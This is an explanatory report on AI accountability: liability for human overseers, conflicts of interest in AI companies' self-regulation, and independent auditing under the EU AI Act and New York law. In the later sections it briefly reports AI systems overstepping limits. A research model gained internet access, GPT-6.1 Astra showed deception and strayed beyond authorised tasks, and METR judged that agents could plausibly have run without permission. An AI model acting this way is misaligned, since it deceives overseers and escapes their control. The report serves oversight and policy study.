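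Custers and colleagues describe the same pattern with weapons. Manufacturers say the user is responsible, while commanders blame the weapon's limitations. Custers and colleagues add that it may be hard to win a product liability claim if the technology did exactly what its makers intended. A CV tool that correctly displays a bad recommendation for a human to check could raise the same problem.

The recruiter would rarely have to pay damages, because employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work. But she could lose her job, and in more serious cases an overseer could be prosecuted, as Vasquez was. The shield would mainly benefit the vendor, while the employer would pay the damages and the recruiter would be blamed.

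Article 14 of the AI Act makes the provider responsible for designing a system that people can oversee effectively. Certification of the Air France autopilot left the handover to the pilots. Under Article 14, the provider could be responsible for a similar failure, because it must get the interaction between person and machine right. If a hiring tool hides the CV, or if trained recruiters with enough time still miss the tool's mistakes, their failure is evidence against the provider. The provider also cannot dismiss careless approvals as misuse if it should have foreseen them.

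This reply is right about who has the duty, but a vendor can build an excellent tool and still have no control over an employer that allows 32 seconds per CV. And the applicant would still have to claim compensation under another law, without the presumption of a defect that the Product Liability Directive offers people with physical injuries.

### What would a court need to see?

The fact that an overseer approved a bad decision does not show whose fault it was. The evidence a court needs depends on whom the claimant wants to hold responsible:

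| Defendant | What the evidence must show | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The design made mistakes hard to notice or correct, the provider knew or should have known, and a better design would probably have prevented the harm | User tests, complaints, logs from other customers, rival products |
| Deployer | It ignored the instructions or gave the overseer too little time, training or authority, and this probably affected the outcome | Caseloads, training records, emails from managers, past overrides |
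| Overseer | She had what she needed and ignored a warning that a competent colleague would have acted on | Activity logs, colleagues' results on similar cases |

The last row resembles the "substitution test" that the psychologist James Reason popularised among safety investigators. They ask whether another competent person in the same position might well have made the same mistake. If nine out of ten recruiters would miss the same error, replacing one who did will not solve the problem.

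Causation is often the hardest part to prove. In the Tesla case, an expert for the plaintiffs thought the stricter controls Tesla introduced in a later recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, because they would have suspended McGee from using Autopilot. But the plaintiffs' experts also accepted that his phone might have distracted him even without Autopilot, and that limiting where Autopilot worked would not have stopped him from accelerating. The jury still found for the plaintiffs, but another jury could reasonably have disagreed.

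The provider also usually holds the evidence about the design. Electrek reports that Tesla denied having some of the crash data the plaintiffs wanted, but an outside researcher retrieved it. In October 2025 Judge Bloom sanctioned the company for violations she called "willful" and "deliberate". An overseer accused of carelessness may need such data to defend herself, and she is unlikely to have a researcher who can recover it.

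### What makes an overseer real?

Porter and colleagues propose that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of an unrealistic role is having to take over a self-driving car instantly. Under these criteria, the recruiter needs time, information, authority and protection from reprisal. Her employer must not set a target that she can meet only by skipping CVs, and she needs a way to learn whether her past decisions were right. She must also be able to use her authority without losing her job or her bonus.

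An employer can check most of this before anything goes wrong. If its recruiter has never overridden the tool, it can ask her why, and insert deliberate mistakes to see whether she notices. If she has overridden it, the employer can look at what happened to her afterwards.

Article 26 of the AI Act covers the first three fairly well by requiring competence, training, authority and support. Protection from reprisal is weaker. EU whistleblowing law protects people who report breaches of the Act, but an overseer who disagrees with the tool has not reported a breach. The GDPR forbids organisations from dismissing or penalising data protection officers, who monitor GDPR compliance, for doing their job. The AI Act has no equivalent for overseers. If the recruiter reinstates 50 applicants and delays hiring by a week, nothing in the Act expressly stops her manager from giving the job to someone who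 approves faster.

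## What conflicts of interest arise when AI companies regulate themselves?

An AI company that decides whether its own model is safe enough to release loses money by waiting. For the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, companies have mostly made these decisions under rules they wrote themselves. This is a conflict of interest because the people who judge a risk gain from judging it to be small, even if they are acting in good faith.

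### Why a company stops too early

Suppose a developer has finished a model with a 10% chance of causing $3.2 billion of harm, or an expected harm of $320 million. Each week of further testing halves that chance and costs the developer $16 million in lost sales. If the harm occurs, the developer bears a quarter of it, through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people bear the rest.

| Weeks of testing | Cost of waiting ($m) | Expected harm ($m) | Developer's share of the harm ($m) | Developer's total ($m) | Total for everyone ($m) |
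|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 320 | 80 | 80 | 320 |
| 1 | 16 | 160 | 40 | 56 | 176 |
| 2 | 32 | 80 | 20 | **52** | 112 |
| 3 | 48 | 40 | 10 | 58 | 88 |
| 4 | 64 | 20 | 5 | 69 | **84** |
| 5 | 80 | 10 | 2.5 | 82.5 | 90 |

The developer does best by stopping after two weeks, but four weeks would be best for everyone taken together. The third week costs $16 million and prevents $40 million of expected harm, but it saves the developer only $10 million.

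Delaying a release to test it also deprives customers of its benefits. If those benefits were worth $10 million a week, the best length of testing would fall from four weeks to three, which is still longer than the developer would choose.

AI developers often do not pay for all the harm they cause, because victims often cannot trace or prove it. A company also cannot pay more than it has, so a developer worth $100 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage would pay for at most a tenth of it.

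Competition makes this worse. Suppose a rival is about to release a similar model, and each week the developer delays on its own would cost it $45 million because customers would switch. The first week of testing would reduce its share of the harm by only $40 million, so it releases the model at once. If the rival reasons the same way, each expects to lose $80 million, compared with $52 million if both had tested for two weeks. A law that binds both companies could get them to test for that long, which a promise by one of them could not do.

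Caution can also be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the incident, OpenAI introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing power it needs.

### Writing and revising the danger thresholds

Many leading developers have published safety frameworks that set out which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. Each company writes these capability thresholds itself and can change them.

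Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

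Anthropic's pledge was always weaker than it sounded. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent ones. Few people seem to have read the pledge that way. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change to the policy, a critic wrote that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding on more than a dozen occasions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

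The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delaying a highly capable model in two situations, when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless competitor, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to do so.

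Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. The old policy attached a severe consequence to crossing a threshold, which gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had crossed one. They think honesty about what a company will do is better than a promise it would not keep. They also value the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months and which explain why it went ahead despite the risks. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

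Small changes in wording can matter as much as dropped pledges. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which it redefined in February 2026 and revised again in April and July. It now considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation.

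The July revision clarified that the second condition compares progress with its earlier pace, not with what the pace would be without AI. Suppose models used to improve ninefold a year by some measure, and that without AI's help this would now have slowed to threefold. If AI research tools keep it at ninefold, they have doubled the speed of progress, because a ninefold improvement would otherwise take two years. But the pace is the same as before, so the condition is not met. Anthropic argues that progress in such a case may continue steadily instead of accelerating. That view is reasonable, but a company close to the threshold also benefits from adopting it.

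OpenAI has also changed its framework. The first version, from December 2023, barred the company from further developing a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. The April 2025 version let OpenAI relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly disclosed the change and judged that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again as its Astra model neared the critical threshold for hacking abilities.

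A company might rewrite a rule just as it is about to apply because it wants to avoid the rule, or because a serious incident has just shown that its rules were inadequate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classified Astra as critical, the first of the company's models to reach that level, and said that this required stronger safeguards. An outsider could better judge the revision by listing what the new version permits that the old one forbade.

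*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. It notes that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has adapted its commitments or retreated from them. Anthropic publishes such a record, so the changes to its research threshold are easy to follow.

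### Grading its own tests

The company also decides whether it has met its own standard. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. In October it declared the goal complete, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

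This test was better than many because it compared Anthropic's automated system with outsiders. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran both sides of the comparison, and judged whose findings were more substantial. If it had judged the system's findings less substantial, it would have had to keep working on the problem or admit that it had missed its goal.

The same people are often responsible for both safety and revenue. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They need approval from the board and a separate trust only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends removing that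 power.

A company that regulates itself also decides how many people check its systems. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Controlling what outsiders learn

After an incident, the company whose conduct is in question usually has most of the evidence. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues observe that nearly everything the public knows about the Hugging Face incident comes from four sources. OpenAI produced two, a technical report and a conference briefing. The others are a blog post by Hugging Face and the report by METR and Redwood Research.

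Critics have used OpenAI's disclosures against it, and a company that expects this may disclose less. According to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, outside researchers and other companies have since revealed at least a dozen more cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI. The public would not have learned of these from OpenAI's own account of the attack.

### Employees who disagree

Employees often know about a danger long before anyone outside the company does, but many of them own shares in it. Suppose an engineer owns shares worth $2 million and knows of a problem that would delay a product and reduce the share price by 10%. If she reports it and her managers act on it, she loses $200,000.

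A company can also use shares to keep former employees quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI apologised, abandoned the practice and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. Anthropic now promises not to use such agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

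Dismissal is a more direct threat. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides:

- **OpenAI** said that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.
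- **The researchers** accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared.

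The public evidence does not show who is right. A company has to protect some information, even from disclosure by well-meaning staff, and OpenAI has not said exactly what the three disclosed. But OpenAI decided what counted as sensitive, investigated the alleged breach and chose the punishment, even though the case involved contact with the people examining its conduct. It would help to know whether OpenAI had responded in the same way to similar disclosures on subjects less awkward for the company.

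The dismissals may affect other employees even if they were justified. The researchers fear that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals has made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. Employees who don't know exactly what they are allowed to say have good reason to be very cautious, which could mean telling an outside evaluator less than the evaluator needs to know.

### Lobbying and elections

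AI companies also try to influence the laws that would replace their own rules. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told the US Senate that government regulation would be critical. The following month, TIME published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in 2022, while they were negotiating the AI Act. OpenAI argued in the paper that GPT-3, its general-purpose language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system.

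OpenAI had a reasonable case, because the danger of a general-purpose model depends heavily on how it is used, and the final Act regulates such models separately. But accepting OpenAI's argument would also have moved the heaviest duties from the company to its customers. Officials need to hear from companies that understand the technology, but those companies are likely to emphasise whatever favours them. OpenAI's later support for an Illinois bill that would shield developers from liability for some disasters raises the same concern.

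When AI companies, their executives and their investors fund election campaigns, they help choose the legislators who will regulate the industry. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group. Many people who worry about AI will prefer that group's aims, but the donation creates the same conflict of interest.

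### Technical standards

A provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the AI Act, so the people who draft the standards have a lot of influence over what the Act requires in practice.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the European committee on AI standards in January 2025. It found that more than half of the committee's roughly 140 members worked for companies or consultancies, and only a small share came from civil society.

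Companies have good reasons to help draft standards, since a standard that engineers cannot apply is useless. But drafting takes years of meetings, and a large company can pay several people to attend, while a small consumer group may be able to send only one person to some of them.

AI companies' influence on standards may be hard to see because the choices look technical. A standard on human oversight could require a CV-screening tool to have an override button, or require the provider to measure how many wrong rejections recruiters catch. The button is much cheaper, and a committee could choose it without anyone openly arguing for weaker protection.

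### Have companies kept their promises?

Several groups have tried to measure how well AI companies regulate themselves. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored companies on eight promises they made to the US government, most of them in 2023. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which companies have published the safety frameworks they promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Stelling and colleagues graded the content of those frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute's index covers safety practices more broadly.

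| Assessment | Method | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies, 30 yes-or-no indicators | Evidence to 31 December 2024 | Average 53%; OpenAI highest at 83%, Apple lowest at 13% |
| METR | 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments | December 2025 | 12 had published a framework, 6 had not, and IBM and Samsung had partly complied |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks, 65 weighted criteria based on industries such as aviation | Published December 2025 | Median 18%; Anthropic highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8% |
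| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies, 37 indicators, grades from seven experts | Evidence to 3 June 2026 | Anthropic C+; OpenAI and Google DeepMind C; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral F |

The White House scores measure what companies have shown publicly, which may differ from what they have done. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numerical settings someone would need to steal to copy a model. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some may have had good security that they did not want to describe, and a few hardly developed models of their own. But Wang and colleagues also accepted companies' own documents as evidence, so a company could score well by describing its work favourably.

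The Seoul signatories had promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, so their compliance is simpler to judge. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts IBM and Samsung as failures and so finds that eight of the 20 signatories broke their promise, including all three Chinese companies. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging France's Mistral and China's Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, to publish full frameworks. Nobody had the power to penalise either company for breaking the Seoul promise.

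Stelling and colleagues graded the commitments in the companies' frameworks but did not check whether the companies follow them. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every point would score 54%, three times the median, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

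California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them or word them vaguely, since vague promises are hard to break.

The index relies most on opinion. The Future of Life Institute, itself a campaign group, chose the reviewers. They weighted the evidence as they saw fit, and their individual grades are confidential. Someone who thinks catastrophic risks are exaggerated would probably have graded the companies more generously. The companies' ranking may be more informative than their grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model works.

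One of its findings, which depends less on judgement, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. This is what one would expect from the example of the two developers. A company can promise to wait when it has little to lose by waiting, but it has a strong reason to withdraw the promise as the loss gets closer.

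### The case for self-regulation

Companies know things about their models that regulators do not, and they can act faster. Anthropic's framework appeared two years before California passed its law on frontier AI. Williams and Freund report that 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks and that these helped shape the laws in California, New York and the EU. Legislators could build on what companies had already tried. About two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published early guidelines on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an activity is acceptably safe. Congress had passed no law in response to the attack by early December.

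Reputation can also push companies to be more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Amodei has a stake in this claim, but the mechanism is plausible while skilled researchers are scarce. It works less well for practices that job candidates cannot observe.

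The best evidence for self-regulation is that companies have sometimes accepted real costs:

- OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.
- It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.
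- In November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also began moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety work, in addition to dozens it had already moved, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

These decisions show that AI companies sometimes put safety before a release date, but they are weaker evidence that companies will do so whenever they should. OpenAI chose both the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed and the standard it had to meet, and outsiders do not know how many other models nearly failed and still went on sale.

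A careless company might have shelved the model too. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks, and customers would dislike both. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a careful one would shelve such a model 90% of the time and a careless one 60%. Learning that the developer shelved the model should then raise the observer's confidence that the developer is careful only from 50% to 60%.

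The decision would be more revealing if the danger fell entirely on strangers and customers liked the product. OpenAI was also under investigation over the Hugging Face attack by September, so its caution may partly reflect fear of regulators and courts, which would be evidence that outside pressure works.

Caution may also cost companies less than they expect. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the six-week delay became public. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the shares may have risen for other reasons, but investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster. If investors reward careful companies, the conflict of interest is smaller than in the invented example. A proper test would require a much longer delay, in which a competitor gained customers.

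### Companies that ask for regulation

Amodei announced the delay and asked for new laws in the same essay. He proposes mandatory risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI can be used to build better AI. One limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. He opposes a complete pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

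David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In October 2025, he had accused Anthropic of pursuing such a strategy through "fear-mongering".

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain rules that protect them from competition. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 40% for one that earns $50 million. The large company might gain more from having fewer small competitors than it pays to comply.

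A law can avoid much of this by exempting small developers, and Anthropic favours sparing them unnecessary burdens in its own policy. An exemption does not help a company just large enough to be covered, or one that hopes to grow. But it weakens the simplest version of the charge, that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups.

Amodei's proposals also differ in whom they would hurt. Audits and risk assessments are largely fixed costs, which favour big companies. A waiting period would hold back Anthropic's best models while the company is among the leaders, although it could also protect a leader from a rival catching up quickly.

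A company can have an innocent reason for wanting rules that bind everyone. In the earlier example, each developer would be better off if a law made both test for two weeks, even though neither would do so alone. Anthropic's behaviour fits this explanation. It will try a 14-day waiting period by itself, which is less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants the law to impose on everyone. Sacks could reply that a company seeking protection from competition would behave the same way.

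Motives therefore cannot settle the dispute, and both sides have something to gain. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in young AI companies generally benefit from light regulation. It is more useful to ask what each rule would do, whether it would still make sense if a company's critics had proposed it, and who would control its details.

The most important detail in Amodei's plan may be what counts as a "significantly more powerful" model. A definition that is too broad could delay competitors that pose little danger, while one that is too narrow could let the developers it was meant to slow down avoid it. Anthropic has had to redefine its own threshold for AI research three times in 2026, which suggests that defining such thresholds is difficult. This is also a reason not to let the companies that would have to wait write the definition.

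## What would make outside checks on AI companies independent?

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can hire a lenient one. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from India, where economists changed how factories' pollution auditors got their work and then measured the effects on both the audits and the pollution.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The state recertified audit teams every two years, limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But auditors often charged less than it would have cost to collect and analyse the samples, which suggests that some auditors skipped some of them.

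Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. About half of the plants kept the old arrangement. At the others:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with the average of 24,000 that the other plants reported paying;
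- independent engineers remeasured a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning;
- in the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

The engineers also visited some plants under the old system. About 56% of their readings there met the legal limits, while the auditors had reported about 85% as compliant.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
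|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. So many readings in that narrow band suggest that auditors were inventing numbers that would not attract attention. The new system reduced this but did not end it.

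Pollution at the plants with the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings, and the dirtiest plants improved most. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the change did not come from using better auditors.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked the work. Spot checks would do little if plants could still choose auditors known for leniency, and random assignment would not help if the fee was too low to pay for real measurements.

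The regulator also acted on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had the water or electricity cut off at about one plant in ten. If nobody had acted on the audits, even honest ones would have given the plants much less reason to clean up.

### Which parts carry over to AI?

Random assignment and central payment would be easy to apply to audits of hiring software. A public agency could collect a fee from every employer that uses such software, keep a list of qualified auditors and pick one at random for each employer. The employer could not replace an auditor who found a problem.

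Spot checks would work for hiring software too, because a second auditor can recalculate the pass rates of men and women from the same records. If each report has a one-in-five chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has about an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

These methods are harder to use for the most dangerous capabilities of advanced models. Engineers can measure smoke with an instrument, but they have none for measuring how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon. Two competent teams might honestly disagree, and paying them to agree could teach them to copy the most common opinion. A regulator could secretly plant a known flaw in a model to see whether the teams find it, as an agency can plant errors to test its human overseers, but this would only test how thoroughly they check for the kinds of flaw somebody had thought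 to plant.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor, and the pilots could not recover.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, delegates much of this work to employees of the manufacturer, known as authorised representatives. Boeing's representatives act for the FAA, but Boeing pays their salaries. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) called this an inherent conflict of interest. Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 one representative raised concerns inside Boeing, including about the flight-control software MCAS activating repeatedly, but did not pass them on to the FAA.

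Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff, argues that two fatal crashes of a compliant plane show that the rules were flawed. It blames Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA that had come to serve the industry.

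Delegation has an advantage, since Boeing's engineers knew the plane better than anyone at the FAA. The representative in 2016 had the right information and noticed a real problem, but had no reliable route to someone outside Boeing who could stop the plane. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA itself to approve the representatives and forbidding Boeing's managers to interfere with their work. An AI developer that appoints its own staff as safety evaluators, even with a regulator's approval, would need similar rules.

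### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has come closest to testing compulsory AI audits. *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, allows an employer to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

The law bars the auditor from having a financial stake in the company, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat. The law covers race and sex but not age or disability, so it would not have helped much with most of the claims against Workday. It also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a terrible result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

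Employers also largely decide whether the law covers them. The city's rules apply only if a tool's output replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor. Two employers could use the same software and have different duties because one says its recruiters give more weight to interviews.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students posing as job seekers checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The law may not cover some of the other employers, and some may have commissioned an audit but decided that publishing it was too risky. The maximum fine is about $550,000 a year, but a lawsuit based on an unfavorable audit could cost much more.

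Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later spent hundreds of hours searching for audits for their paper *Auditing the Audits*. They found 116, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to see whether a tool has improved.

Most of the published results met the four-fifths guideline, but Gerchick and colleagues show that missing data could hide violations. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women pass a screening tool. The ratio is 0.84, which meets the guideline. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and 10 of them passed. If all 40 were women, the true ratio would be 0.74, and if all were men, it would be 0.98. We can't tell from the audit alone which ratio is closer to the truth.

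The rules also do not specify how auditors should get access to the tool or what evidence they should collect, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Most employers rent their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can normally see the model or its training data.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to report a hiring tool, 75% of their calls never reached the department.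 According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department mostly waited for complaints, which was a poor strategy for a harm that applicants seldom notice. The comptroller concluded that the department could look for violations itself. The department fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to look for violations beyond complaints or to study why it received so few complaints. It has since gained a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and algorithmic decisions are among its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Better enforcement could get more employers to publish audits, but it would not change who picks the auditor.

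### Outside evaluators of advanced models

METR, the research organisation that helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident, relies on donations rather than money from the companies it studies. Barnes says in *ElizabethBarnes’s Quick takes* that METR has not accepted payment from leading AI developers for running evaluations. METR discloses that the companies do give it free use of their models.

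METR depends on AI companies for access. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how the companies used and monitored the models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started running without permission on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation hard to shut down.

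The companies could not veto the report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. But each company could withdraw until it approved the use of its confidential information, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. A company that expected an embarrassing result could therefore have withdrawn without readers knowing. The companies could also remove confidential details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the details were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

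METR acknowledges that its need for good relations affected its judgement. It objected to relatively few redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither fully defensible nor especially relevant. It stands by its conclusions and says that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". An older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, says that METR had not meant to claim it had audited anything. Critics who fault METR for failing as an auditor hold it to a standard it did not set itself, but companies should not present its work as an audit.

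Its investigation of the Hugging Face incident had tighter limits. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The original plan was for two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data, according to a passage quoted in an online discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but the investigators had no right to return.

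*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI also set the investigation's period as 7 to 13 July. The tests had resumed on 7 July after only partial fixes, so the period began just after the management decisions most relevant to whether OpenAI was careless. An investigator appointed by a court or regulator could have examined events from May onward.

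### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including recruitment, credit and benefits, Article 43 lets the provider do this itself. The vendor of a CV-screening tool, for example, can examine its own documents, sign a declaration that the tool complies and put the CE mark on it without any outside review.

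Biometric systems are an exception, because their providers may assess themselves only if they fully follow official EU standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, a private or public organisation that a member state has authorised to certify products. Many of the products in Annex I, such as medical devices, already need one under other EU laws.

Notified bodies have much better access than New York's auditors. For a biometric system, they can examine the training and test data, run their own tests, and as a last resort inspect the model itself. They can also refuse or withdraw a certificate. But the provider normally chooses the notified body and pays it. The provider has to declare that it has not applied to another body at the same time, which prevents it from collecting several opinions and using the most favorable. It can still apply first to the body with the most lenient reputation.

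The EU's lawmakers limited outside certification partly because certifiers had little experience with these risks. The Commission can later extend the requirement to other areas of Annex III. Until then, the main outside check on most hiring and credit tools will come from authorities after the tools are on sale. Those authorities choose their own targets and can demand documents, so they could inspect tools at random, much like Gujarat's spot checks, rather than repeat New York's mistake of waiting for complaints.

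### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its powers increase in steps:

1. It can request documents and information. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and the company can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.
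2. If the information is not enough, or if there may be serious risks on a European scale, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through the company's software interface and to source code.
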